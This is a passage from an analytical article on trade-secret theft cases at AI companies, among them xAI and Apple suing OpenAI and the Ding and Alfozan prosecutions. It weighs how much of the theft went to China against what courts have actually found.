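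xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, which Li understood, and wanted the secrets of Grok 4. Lin dismissed that version in June. According to The Jakarta Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she considered it routine to ask job candidates about their previous work. OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a campaign of harassment by Musk.

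These were alleged algorithmic secrets, the kind described in the warnings about China. A Chinese company that learned a method in a job interview would be just as hard to sue and much harder for courts to reach.

The largest claim by number of secrets concerns devices rather than AI models. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 and now says it has identified at least 481 stolen secrets. Apple alleges that Tang Tan, now OpenAI's hardware chief, moved tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). OpenAI denies wanting or needing Apple's secrets. In November it accused Apple of obtaining prototype documents through an employee who spent six months at OpenAI before returning to Apple (WAM, *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers*, 2026). No court has decided either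 claim.

Apple's case is called *Apple v. Liu*, after one of the defendants. Sorting disputes by surname, as Kim's study of earlier prosecutions did, would put the cases against Li and Liu in the Chinese category, although the alleged recipient in both was OpenAI.

### How much theft the cases document

| Case | Alleged secrets | Alleged destination | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
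| Ding (criminal) | Google's AI chips and training systems | Two companies in China | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage, appealing |
| Alfozan (criminal) | Recordings of OpenAI meetings | None stated; prosecutors cite Saudi contacts | Not-guilty plea, trial in January |
| xAI against OpenAI (civil) | Methods behind Grok 4 | OpenAI | Dismissed twice |
| Apple against OpenAI (civil) | 481 secrets, mostly about hardware | OpenAI | Undecided |
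| OpenAI against Apple (civil) | Prototype documents | Apple | Undecided |

China was the destination in one of the two criminal cases and in none of the other three cases. These proportions mean little with so few cases, and the list may be incomplete. Only Ding's case has led to a finding of theft, and no court has found that a government directed an insider at an AI company.

A count of criminal cases will also exaggerate the foreign share of theft. Theft between American companies tends to end up in civil court, while a company in Beijing is harder to sue and prosecutors have made theft for China a priority. But any count from court records will miss people who were careful. Ding and Alfozan each allegedly left a large collection of files as evidence, which someone who memorised a method would not.

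The lack of a proven Chinese state agent is some evidence about how many there are, but its strength depends on how often such people get caught. Suppose that ten had worked at AI companies for three years, and that each had a 5% chance per year of ending up in a public case. The chance of no case at all would be about 21% (0.95^30). With 100 spies, it would be about one in five million (0.95^300). But if the annual chance of a public case were only 1%, the chance of no case among 100 spies would be about 5%. These rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies and the FBI has a good basis for choosing among them. The record makes hundreds of careless spies unlikely but is only weak evidence against a few careful ones.

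Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers believe that far more theft happens than reaches a court. They can point out that prosecutors may not want to reveal their sources at a trial. They can also cite Ding's acquittal to argue that it is so hard to prove what a thief thought about a foreign government that a theft which did benefit Beijing could be recorded as ordinary theft.

Critics of the China Initiative such as Yang fault prosecutors for pursuing people over mere ties to China. The part of Ding's case that the court left standing fits Sun's view that most Chinese spy cases are about money. The senators who wrote to AI companies in April cited Ding's conviction while the espionage verdict still stood. His is the only such case at an AI company, and calling it proven espionage for Beijing now overstates the record.

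These two positions are less opposed than they look. There may be many more thefts than have reached court, but very few ordered by a government. On the evidence so far, a thief at an AI company is more likely to be an ambitious employee than an agent following a government's orders, though ambitious employees are also easier to catch.

A better count would have to come from the companies. The reporting rules that Banks and Gillibrand proposed could capture incidents that never reach a prosecutor, but the public would still have to rely on court cases unless the Pentagon published the totals.
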